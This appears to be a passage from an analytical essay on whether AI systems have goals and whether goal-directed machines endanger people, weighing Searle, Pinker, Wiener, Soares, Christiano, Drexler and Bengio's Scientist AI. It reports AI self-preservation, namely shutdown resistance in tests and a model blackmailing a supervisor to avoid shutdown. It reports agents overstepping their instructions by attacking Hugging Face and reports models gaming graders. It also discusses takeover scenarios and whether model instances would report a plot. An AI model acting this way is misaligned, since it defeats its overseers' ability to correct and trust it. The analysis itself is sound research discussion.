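The original instructions may have been ambiguous. The models had a task to complete and no reason to think the shutdown was more than an interruption. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested this explanation in 2025 by telling three leading models that complying meant continuing to request the next problem. Resistance disappeared completely. It also disappeared when they told the model it was being shut down so that the developers could wipe it and replace it with a more capable system. If the models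 had been trying to survive, that reason should have made them resist more.

Ambiguous instructions and instrumental reasoning are compatible explanations for the resistance. A model that takes finishing the problems to be its main instruction, and avoids a shutdown to finish them, is doing what the coffee robot does. Clearer instructions change what the model is trying to achieve, so shutdown is no longer an obstacle. The results are evidence against survival being a final goal of these models, but they do not show that a model with a task will always allow shutdown. Grok 4 often resisted even after a fairly plain instruction to comply.

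Thorstad gives further reasons for caution about the tests. They involved only one kind of task, and no model could do serious harm by continuing. Most of the resistance that remained after the models were told to comply came from Grok 4. He also discusses another experiment, in which Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Claude may have been trying to survive or to protect some other goal, or it may have been playing the part that the emails suggested.

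Researchers could distinguish the first two explanations by convincing the model that another system will finish its work just as well after the shutdown. A model that resists shutdown only to get the work done would then have no reason to resist.

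## The objection that machines without desires are no threat

A robot that disables its off switch in order to fetch coffee has no wish to live, and many people think this is exactly why nobody should fear machines. In their view, only a creature that wants something turns on its makers, and machines want nothing. The objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A machine will harm people on its own initiative only if it wants something.
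2. Only a being with a certain kind of mind can want something.
3. AI systems do not have that kind of mind.
4. So AI systems will not harm people on their own initiative.

The words "on its own initiative" exclude cases where somebody uses AI as a weapon, or where a machine does damage the way a falling crane does. People who make the objection usually accept those dangers. They disagree with one another about what kind of mind wanting requires. The philosopher John Searle thought it had to be conscious. The psychologist Steven Pinker, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador trace wanting to natural selection, so a good answer to Searle may not answer them.

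### Searle's argument from consciousness

In 2014 Searle reviewed Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for the New York Review of Books. Bostrom had warned that a machine much more intelligent than people might destroy them in pursuit of its goals. Searle replied that computers have, literally, "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", and only behave as if they had them. In his view, the chess computer Deep Blue did not even know it was playing chess when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. He argued that fear of a machine with malicious motives makes sense only if the motives are real, and that they can't be real without consciousness.

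Kasparov lost the match even if Deep Blue had no desire to win. Searle's argument also concerns malice, which plays no part in Bostrom's best-known example. In that example, an AI with the goal of making paperclips turns everything within reach into paperclips, including people.

Searle conceded that a conscious programmer could easily build robots that kill every human they recognise, so he agreed that a machine can hunt people down without being conscious. He considered it unrealistic that computers would set out to do so *on their own*. A person who programs a robot to kill wants the killing, but training can give a machine a goal that nobody wanted, as it did with the game-playing agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level. If such a goal were dangerous, the machine could pursue it as efficiently as Searle's robots would, without any conscious being ever having wanted the result.

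### The argument from evolution

Pinker allows that machines can have goals. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) he defined intelligence as the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, and said that the goal itself comes from somewhere else: "being smart is not the same as wanting something". People combine intelligence with ambition because natural selection is a competition, and our ancestors' rivals were other clever primates. Engineers design AI, so Pinker sees no reason to expect the same combination there. Half joking, he cited women as an example of highly intelligent beings without the urge to conquer.

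LeCun and Zador made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They compared intelligence to horns, which help an animal win fights for dominance but don't give it the urge to dominate. Pinker has since repeated the point more sharply. A reader in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* quotes his remark about people who imagine that a tool will develop "an alpha-male lust for domination", and Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduces his complaint that the whole discussion is "unmoored from evolutionary biology". More recent versions also try to explain why people imagine such machines. Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, thinks we imagine machines rebelling because we credit them with human emotions and drives. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that stories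 about AI developing a will to survive reveal more about us than about language models.

Pinker and the others are right that intelligence doesn't bring a drive for dominance with it. The best chess programs have beaten every human player for two decades without showing any interest in power. Bostrom agrees, and his *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Pinker infers from this that we have no reason to expect machines to be hostile, but Bostrom infers that we have no reason to expect kindness from them either.

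Bostrom then adds instrumental goals, which Pinker's argument leaves out. Stuart Russell made this point to LeCun and Zador in a public Facebook discussion in 2019, using the example of the robot that disables its off switch so that it can fetch coffee. The robot has no hatred, survival instinct or evolutionary history, so the absence of these things doesn't show that it will leave the switch alone. LeCun answered that the robot no longer has a reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. He also thought that engineers would have to be incredibly stupid to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.

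This argument, which concerns engineers rather than evolution, is better than the one about horns. But it supports a prediction of safety only if developers can decide what goals their systems end up with, and developers who train a system don't write its goals down the way LeCun's engineers would. Arepo, however, counts instrumental convergence among the sweeping predictions that people made before they had any evidence, and thinks such predictions have a very poor record. That is a reason to want evidence about particular systems, whichever argument one finds more convincing.

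Evolution may also affect AI indirectly, because language models learn from text by people who feared death and competed for status. A model can therefore produce what a frightened or ambitious person would write, and an agent can act on that text. Whether the ambition is real or imitated makes little difference to the people the agent affects.

### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, who had helped to define purpose as negative feedback, gave the standard reply to this objection in 1960, before the objection's modern versions appeared. His *Science* paper *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* recalls W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple use a magic charm to wish for £200. A man from the factory where their son works then arrives to tell them that machinery has killed their son, and offers £200 in compensation. The charm harms them without any grudge, by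 granting exactly what they asked for.

Wiener's example was a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for scoring the games don't match what a country really wants, the machine may find a strategy that wins on points but destroys the country. He worried most about machines that act too fast for anyone to intervene. He wrote that we had better be sure the purpose we put into such a machine is what we really desire and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

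Wiener had cited Arthur Samuel's draughts program as a machine that learned to beat its maker. A few months later, Samuel published a refutation in the same journal. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and "does not possess a will". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer supplied.

Wiener could have accepted all of this. The war-game machine in his example has no will of its own and serves a purpose its programmers gave it. But the programmers described that purpose badly, and a machine that faithfully carries out a bad description is more dangerous than one that ignores it. In *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, Walsh (2026) applies the same idea to prompts, warning that a badly thought-out prompt could have disastrous consequences if an advanced AI acts on it. Midas, like the couple with the monkey's paw, got what he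 asked for when everything he touched turned to gold.

Pinker answered in 2018 that it was absurd to imagine a machine clever enough to turn the planet into paperclips without realising that nobody wanted this. He considered weighing conflicting aims and reading people's intentions a large part of intelligence. This is a reasonable criticism of the genie stories, and language models have largely supported it, since they usually understand what people mean. But a system can understand what someone wants without acting on it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 continued even after recognising that the attack was outside their instructions.

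Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on this gap in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). By "wanting" they mean steering towards an outcome, as a chess program does when it defends its queen, and they leave open whether the machine feels anything. Wiener and Samuel assumed that somebody puts the purpose into the machine, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that modern developers don't, because training selects whatever internal machinery happens to score well. Evolution selected people for seeking energy-rich food, and people ended up liking sweetness so much that they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. In the same way, they expect a trained AI to end up wanting things that only resemble what its developers rewarded.

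### Gowers's three probabilities

The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to make this objection. In an unreleased three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, recorded in January 2025, he argued mainly that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us all, and he doubted that it would have any. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) now calls his arguments from that time "layer-1" arguments, which come to mind when people first consider a subject and already have well-known answers. He reconsidered them after Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, left mathematics research for AI safety and asked him to advise a new institute.

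His definition of wanting is now close to that of Yudkowsky and Soares. He sets aside felt urges and means "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims", where the aims result from training. As Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, explains, Gowers breaks the probability of extinction into three factors:

$$P(\text{doom}) = P(W)\; P(K \mid W)\; P(A \mid K, W).$$

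The first factor is the chance that AI has wants at all ($W$), the second is the chance that such an AI would want to kill us ($K$), and the third is the chance that it could then do so ($A$). Gowers puts the first at "basically 100%". He thinks the Hugging Face incident and others like it have settled the matter.

Given his definition, this estimate seems right. Cheung argues that a model trained with a reward becomes very good at getting the reward and so wants it. That doesn't follow, because a system can learn to do what earned reward without pursuing reward. But the estimate doesn't depend on this argument, since any aim is enough to make $W$ true.

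The definition matters because the formula has no term for a catastrophe caused by an AI *without* wants. That omission is fair on Gowers's definition, because a machine whose behaviour served no aim could hardly carry out a sustained attack. It would be a serious mistake if $W$ meant felt desire. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that AI systems will have feelings, and a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe whether they do or not. Multiplying the two gives 0.05 per cent. The correct figure is

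$$0.01 \times 0.05 + 0.99 \times 0.05 = 0.05,$$

or 5 per cent, a hundred times higher. Doubts about machine feelings reduce the danger only if a machine without feelings would behave more safely, and Searle gave no reason to think so.

But Gowers's definition is so broad that even a chess program satisfies the first factor, which therefore carries almost no information. Nearly all the uncertainty moves to the second factor, which also needs careful reading. The paperclip machine aims to make paperclips and doesn't stop when people die, but it doesn't aim to kill anybody. Unless "wants to kill us" covers that case, the formula leaves out the danger that Wiener described.

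### Pinker and Alexander

In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that debates reward performance more than truth, but he stood by his claim that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous". His first example was the paperclip machine that uses our bodies as raw material. He also argued that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity of power. He described any intelligent system as "a mechanism which is good at solving some problems but not others", limited by what it can learn from observation and experiment.

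Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that they will eventually surpass people. "My argument requires nothing more complicated or philosophically dubious than this," he wrote. He pointed out that the AI systems best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training for them.

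In Gowers's terms, this part of the exchange is mostly about $A$, what AI will be able to do. Alexander has the stronger argument here, because Pinker's description of intelligence is compatible with a machine that is good at solving nearly every problem that matters in a conflict. But even if Alexander is right, it doesn't follow that such a machine would have any reason to harm people.

*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire written as if by the novelist Ayn Rand, summarizes Alexander's position on motives: a machine can have goals its builders never intended. Robbins's Rand grants this for the sake of argument, then objects that a machine "wants nothing" because people built it to please. Serious writers often raise the same objection. But anyone who grants that a machine can pursue goals nobody gave it has granted everything the warning requires, and denying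 that the machine "wants" those goals is only a disagreement about the word.

Pinker (2026) returned to the subject in November, at much greater length, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He opens with the ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast Alexander helped write. In it, a superintelligent AI waits until its developers believe they have made it safe. It cures most diseases, ends poverty, and covers prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases biological weapons because it finds the remaining humans "too much of an impediment". Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. According to Robbins, Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points".

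Pinker may be right about the figures. But the AI in the passage he quotes removes people because they are in the way of its factories, as the coffee robot removes a switch. It shows no lust for domination, so the argument from evolution does not apply to it. A different weakness of the scenario is that the AI must have a goal that calls for factories across the whole planet, and must keep that goal through years of pretending to have others. Pinker can fairly ask why training would produce such a goal, and settling what "want" means does not answer that question.

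### How "want" changes its meaning

The objection is valid only if "want" means the same thing throughout. The table shows whether the two claims the objection needs are true under each of the four senses.

| Sense of "want" | Must a machine have it to harm people on its own initiative? | Do current AI systems lack it? |
|---|---|---|
| Felt desire | No | Nobody knows, but there is no clear evidence of it |
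| Purpose of one's own | No | Yes, on Shea's account |
| Represented goal | Usually, if the harm takes planning | No for chess engines, disputed for language models |
| Behavioural goal | Yes, if the machine persists despite obstacles | No |

No row supports both claims. The first premise is plausible when "want" means having a behavioural goal, because a machine that doesn't steer towards anything won't evade the people who try to stop it. The second and third premises are plausible when "want" means feeling a desire. Searle's killer robots, for example, want to kill in the first sense but not in the second.

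A defender could try to repair the argument by making a substantial claim about minds, that nothing can pursue a goal flexibly across many situations without also feeling desire. But if that were true, we should suspect that an agent that pursues goals flexibly has feelings, rather than conclude that it's harmless.

The same ambiguity can mislead people who are worried about AI. They can easily slip from showing that a system has a behavioural goal to describing what it will do as if it had a person's ambition, which lasts for decades and extends to money, status and territory. A thermostat's goal has none of these features. Someone who moves from "the agents wanted to pass the test" to "AI wants power" has changed the meaning of "want" as much as Searle did.

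### Which goals, how stable and how wide

Even after the meaning of "goal" is settled, part of the objection remains, because AI systems might not have dangerous goals. Yudkowsky and Soares think that almost any goal different from ours would be dangerous in a powerful enough machine. Carlsmith (2025) disputes this in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, arguing that an AI with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. For example, a translation system might be motivated by some strange feature of sentences and still translate every contract correctly.

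Carlsmith's distinction is useful because it replaces a demand for perfect values with one for good behaviour in particular situations. However, the situations that matter most include any real opportunity to seize power or escape control. Developers can simulate such opportunities in tests, but a capable model may recognise the simulation, and they can't safely test it with a real opportunity.

Stable goals matter because large schemes take time and usually many copies of a system. Suppose a plot needs 100 instances of a model to act in turn, each has a 95 per cent chance of going along, and any one of them could end the plot by telling a human. The chance that all 100 go along is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. A language model's goals often vary with the prompt, which would make such a plot very fragile. But if the plot needs only half of the instances and the others merely decline to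 help, it will almost certainly have enough. The protection therefore comes mainly from instances that report what they see, and in July 2026 investigators found none that tried to.

The scope of a goal is how much of the world it concerns, and for how long. LeCun's point about the delivered coffee is a good point about scope. A machine that has finished a limited task has no further use for resources, whereas one that must keep a factory's output as high as possible for ever can always use more. Most tasks that people give to AI agents are limited, which is some reason to doubt that they will lead to anything like the ending of *AI 2027*.

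But a system with a narrow goal can still use far-reaching methods. The agents in July seem mostly to have been after a passing grade on one test, and they broke into another company's systems to get it. Narrowing a goal limits how long a system has a reason to keep going and how many resources it can use, but doesn't by itself stop the system from interfering with other people's property along the way. Developers therefore have to restrict the methods as well as the task.

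## Whether success at long tasks requires wanting

Most tasks people give AI agents are limited, but they are getting longer. In 2023 language models were still poor at long tasks such as large engineering projects, and they also seemed to want very little. Some observers asked when the people who had predicted goal-driven machines would admit their mistake. Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, replied that the weakness at long tasks and the apparent lack of wants were "more-or-less the same fact". If he is right, models should come to want things as they get better at long tasks.

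### Steering past obstacles

Soares uses "want" in what he calls the behaviourist sense, which amounts to having a behavioural goal. People don't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but they might reasonably say so of a blender that spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

He argues that long tasks in the real world run into surprises that nobody can list in advance. Suppose a job has 200 steps, each with a 2 per cent chance of a problem. A system that can't recover from any problem will finish with probability 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2 per cent. If it recovers from 95 per cent of problems, its chance of failing at each step falls to 0.1 per cent, and it will finish with probability 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 per cent. To recover, it must get round the problem and then return to the same target, because a system that picks a new target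 after every setback won't reach the original one.

Soares admits that this is almost a tautology, because finishing long tasks despite obstacles is close to what he means by wanting. His second claim, that the target a system steers towards need not be the one its developers trained it for, is more substantial, but he offers less support for it.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, describes this gap by distinguishing an agent's *design objectives*, which are what evolution or a developer selected it to do well, from the agent's own goals. Insects help run complex societies because evolution gave them suitable instincts, even though no insect has the society as its goal. Similarly, if developers selected an AI system for profitable trading, it could make a great deal of money on the stock market without understanding how its trades affect anyone.

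A later review of Soares's post calls its main point useful but not new. The point is that investors who complain that AI can't yet run a company by itself and worried people who are relieved that it doesn't pursue long-term goals are describing the same limitation. Overcoming that limitation to satisfy the investors will also produce AI that pursues long-term goals.

### From finishing a task to outlasting it

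Soares then argues that if developers build a system that excels at removing obstacles and it turns out to have the wrong target, they will try to shut it down, and the shutdown will be one more obstacle to the system. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, restated the argument in 2025. MIRI's *The Problem* describes solving problems over a long period as "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior" and says that it requires no human-like desires.

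The step to resisting shutdown is reasonable while the task lasts, for the same reason that the coffee-fetching robot disables its off switch. But a system can be extremely persistent within a task and have no goal that outlasts it. The chess program Stockfish, MIRI's own example, plays relentlessly to win each game, but it does nothing to protect the result afterwards, and if it played White in one game it will play just as hard for Black in the next.

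MIRI can reply that the real world has no equivalent of the edge of the board. An agent running a company will meet lawyers, rivals and regulators, and its developers can't specify in advance which of them it may treat as obstacles. That is a good reason to expect trouble *during* a task. Concluding that the agent will still pursue the goal after the task ends requires a further assumption about the goal's content, for example that the agent wants the company to keep growing forever.

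Ngo gives the best reason to think that training might produce goals that outlast their tasks. People evolved in small groups, yet some now spend their lives trying to influence the whole world or events centuries from now. An AI system rewarded for gathering resources in a small simulation might likewise learn the goal of gathering as many as possible, and keep it when far more became available. But Ngo treats the scale of an agent's goals and its flexibility in pursuing them as separate traits, and an agent may have a lot of one and little of the other. So an agent's persistence at a task doesn't by itself show that its goal will outlast the task.

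The reviewer of Soares's post adds that a system could want to finish a long task and also want to act with integrity, with integrity taking priority when the two conflict. Developers might also be able to build the desire to finish the task so that turning on them never looks like a good way to satisfy it. The reviewer thinks both are possible in principle and says the post discusses neither.

### Answering a question without pursuing the answer

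Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments on the post that Soares's sense of "want" is too weak for arguments about danger. Suppose a system is good at answering "Which action would maximise the expected amount of X?" We can test whether it wants X by asking it the same question about Y. If its advice about Y is equally good, it may just be good at working out what leads to what.

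Christiano accepts that language models can already suggest ways around obstacles when a user asks them to achieve something. But he argues that users can change what such a model "wants" by changing the prompt, whereas arguments about dangerous AI assume that people can't control or test what it wants. He sees a "sleight of hand" in first saying that any system that completes a long task wants to complete it, and then saying that a system that wants something will undermine its developers' safety measures. He thinks the relevant wants are those that stay coherent over time or concern the training objective itself.

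Soares had already answered a similar objection. In a complicated world, nobody can write out a full plan in advance. If a research project consists of ten experiments with four possible results each, a plan covering every sequence of results has 4¹⁰ branches, more than a million. A useful adviser will therefore either recommend running some other reasoning system as events unfold, or ask to see each new result and recommend one step at a time. In the first case, that other system has to be safe. In the second, the adviser is effectively running the project, and calling it an adviser makes it seem safer than it is.

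The reply shows that something has to keep responding to events, but not that the adviser cares how they turn out. Another participant in the discussion imagined an AI that works towards a six-month objective while a person rates each hour of its work by how much it seems to help. Training on those ratings might produce an AI that wants a good rating for the hour, or something else that accompanied good ratings, and doesn't care about the six-month outcome. It might perform worse than an AI trained on final results. But training on results that take six months to arrive is very expensive, so developers have a practical reason to use feedback that comes sooner.

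### Model, prompt and tools

Others thought the disagreement depended on where one draws the system's boundary. A calculator inside a larger machine has no preferences about the world, but the machine as a whole may have some. Similarly, a language model with no lasting goals can be part of an agent that has one, because the prompt contains the goal and the surrounding software repeatedly runs the model to get the next step. One participant said that current models do want things when set up this way, and that future systems will be further along the same spectrum.

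On this view, a long task can consist of many short ones. One of Soares's examples of a hard task was writing a series of books with plenty of foreshadowing. A commenter pointed out that a writer, human or machine, can decide on the ending first, note it down, and add hints while writing the earlier chapters. The plan is then kept in the note, so the model only needs to follow it when writing each chapter.

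One critic predicted that AI systems could do tasks such as writing books with foreshadowing without having a general goal that carried across situations. He gave a 70 per cent chance that by 1 December 2025 an AI would write novels that blinded judges preferred at least half the time to random novels from an American bookshop. He was 85 per cent confident that, if this happened, systems "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it. The implied probability of both is about 60 per cent (0.7 × 0.85).

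The first part is easy to test, but no one had agreed how to measure the second, which is the part that matters for wanting. Another participant thought this would take many new scientific insights. The forecaster suggested asking a random group of AI researchers to rate how much a system seemed to want things. The deadline passed a year ago, and nobody seems to have carried out such a poll. It would have been an imperfect measure, but both sides would have had to say beforehand what evidence would change their minds.

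### Tools, services and agents

Some researchers have proposed designs that would keep competence separate from goals. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, introduced the idea of *tool AI* with the example of Google Maps. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would calculate the best action in the same way and then carry it out. Karnofsky thought that describing the tool as wanting something was a category error, and that the tool had no reason to trick its user.

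Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, developed a similar idea on a larger scale. He expected advanced AI to take the form of many services, each delivering "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". A translation service may need to know a great deal about the world, but it has no use for extra power once it has translated the document. Drexler draws support from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which implies that even a superintelligent system can have a small goal that ends when the job is done. He links self-preservation and the pursuit of resources to goals that have indefinite scope and extend into the indefinite future.

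A planning service might still learn to manipulate its clients. Suppose plan A works 90 per cent of the time when clients adopt it, but only half of them do. Plan B works 60 per cent of the time, and its flattering presentation persuades everyone to adopt it. If developers score the service by overall success, A gets 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and B gets 0.6, so the service learns to flatter. If they score each plan by how well it would work *if adopted*, A scores higher, at 0.9 to B's 0.6. Drexler recommends the second method because it does not reward the service for influencing the client's decision.

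Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that such arrangements are unstable for two reasons, one of which is economic. If a person's approval takes up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of the whole process. In competitions where people and chess programs played as teams, people at first improved the programs' play, but by about 2007 they were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes. Branwen also points out that customers want directions only as a way to reach their destination.

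His other reason is that acting helps a system learn. A system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next or how long to think will often learn more from the same resources than one that can't. He adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose only to communicate, so it can behave as a tool wherever other actions don't help. The proof assumes the agent has enough experience to learn when to stop acting.

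The economic argument has held up well, since developers now sell language models as agents that write and run code. But in the argument about learning, Branwen uses "agent" very broadly. A network that chooses which part of a photograph to examine is taking an action in Branwen's sense, and its only goal may be to label the photograph. Neither argument shows that tools will acquire lasting goals when people turn them into agents.

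*Tools want to become agents* describes another way a tool could become an agent, one that requires no commercial pressure. In the post's example, a tool has to find the best plan for using its owner's resources. The tool is itself one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. The tool can become an agent this way without wanting to, as long as its owner follows its advice.

Drexler accepted that people would want AI systems that plan and act in the world, but he doubted the value of agents that have open-ended goals and keep transforming themselves. Today's agents partly fit the kind he accepted, because most of them receive a task, work on it and stop. But someone has to enforce the limits on their resources and time, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

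### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more radical separation. Its "Scientist AI" would have two parts. One would generate theories to explain the available data, giving more weight to theories that are simpler and to those that fit the data better. The other would use the weighted theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true. The system would be stateless, carrying nothing over from one question to the next.

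Bengio and colleagues say that dangerous agency requires three things: intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goal-directedness, which they define as preferring one outcome to another. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, have very little ability to act, and have no preferences. They illustrate the last point with a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. Suppose 30 per cent of X-rays with a certain appearance come from patients with pneumonia. If the developers score the program with the usual logarithmic rule, its best answer is 0.3. If they make pneumonia cases count $w$ times as much, its best answer becomes

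$$q = \frac{0.3\,w}{0.3\,w + 0.7}.$$

With $w = 2$, this is about 0.46. The first answer depends only on the data, but the second also depends on an arbitrary choice about which cases matter more. Bengio and colleagues count that choice as a preference. A classifier with such a preference still doesn't steer anything, so their idea of goal-directedness covers more than behavioural goals.

In theory, perfect training would leave Scientist AI with only one possible answer to each question, so it couldn't choose answers for their effects. Real training is imperfect, and Bengio and colleagues aim to reduce the resulting errors with more computing power. A prediction can also affect the event it predicts, as when a forecast changes how people vote. The researchers therefore suggest asking the AI what would happen if it didn't exist or had no influence.

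LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, has since published a formal safety case for the predictor, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). In the proposed design, training would never reward the predictor for the real-world consequences of its answers, a property LawZero calls *consequence invariance*. The predictor would also learn to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it could learn from human writing without adopting the writers' aims. LawZero argues that, under stated assumptions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a predictor with dangerous hidden goals. It has proposed experiments to test those assumptions.

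The safety case doesn't cover agents that people build on top of the predictor, and building one would be easy. As Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, a user could repeatedly ask Scientist AI what an agent would do next to achieve a goal, carry out each answer, and feed back the results. The combined system would have a behavioural goal even if the predictor had none. If the best next step were to disable an off switch, a program that carried out every answer would do so. Bengio and colleagues propose using a second copy of the predictor to estimate each answer's probability of harm and block the answer if that probability exceeds a set threshold.

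*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a successful Scientist AI would run into the same alignment failures as agents. This is a fair worry about the whole arrangement, but the design would still have an important advantage over an agent whose goal emerged in training, because the goal would be written in the question, where people could read and change it.

### The record to late 2026

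Soares was writing about models that couldn't do long tasks. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so there is now some evidence to compare with the predictions.

The evidence supports his first claim. Agents that complete long tasks do keep returning to a target after setbacks, and the Hugging Face agents did so for days. Those agents are weaker evidence that long tasks produce this persistence, because OpenAI had deliberately trained most of them to be persistent. Their behavior also fits his second claim, since they pursued a passing grade by means their instructions prohibited.

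By contrast, Christiano expected systems that earn high reward in many different settings to end up wanting reward, or something that reliably goes with it, and he thought this had little to do with the length of the tasks. The experiment on OpenAI's o3, in which later checkpoints increasingly favoured the grader, fits his prediction closely. But it compared stages of one training run rather than short tasks with long ones, so it can't show whether task length also matters.

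The evidence is mixed on whether users can change these goals with a prompt. ChatGPT's usual instructions and software made OpenAI's models far less likely to break into infrastructure. A plain instruction to comply ended GPT-5's resistance to shutdown, but most of Grok 4's resistance remained. Christiano's description therefore fits some models better than others.

The length of the tasks a model completes is weak evidence of how far ahead its goals extend. An agent may work for a day by rereading its notes and choosing one command at a time, and those notes may be all that connects the morning's work with the evening's. To learn about the model's goals, researchers would have to change the notes halfway through and see whether the model returned to the original objective.

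The o3 experiment found a goal that carried across tasks, but each task gave the model a new chance to satisfy it. A model can try to please the grader every time without caring what happens after the grade. Nobody seems to have measured systematically whether agents work towards an outcome after the task involving it ends. The Hugging Face records contain hints that some do, such as agents that developed tools for other agents' tasks, but OpenAI had trained the research model to cooperate, and many of the agents stopped abruptly before submitting an answer.

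To test this directly, researchers could let an agent finish a job, such as setting up a website, then keep the agent running with spare computing time and access to the files while another program starts to undo the work. An agent that wanted the website to last would have a reason to interfere, but one that wanted only to complete the job would not. Some agents might reasonably assume that upkeep was part of the job, so the researchers would need to tell half of them that the client had accepted the website and planned to replace it.
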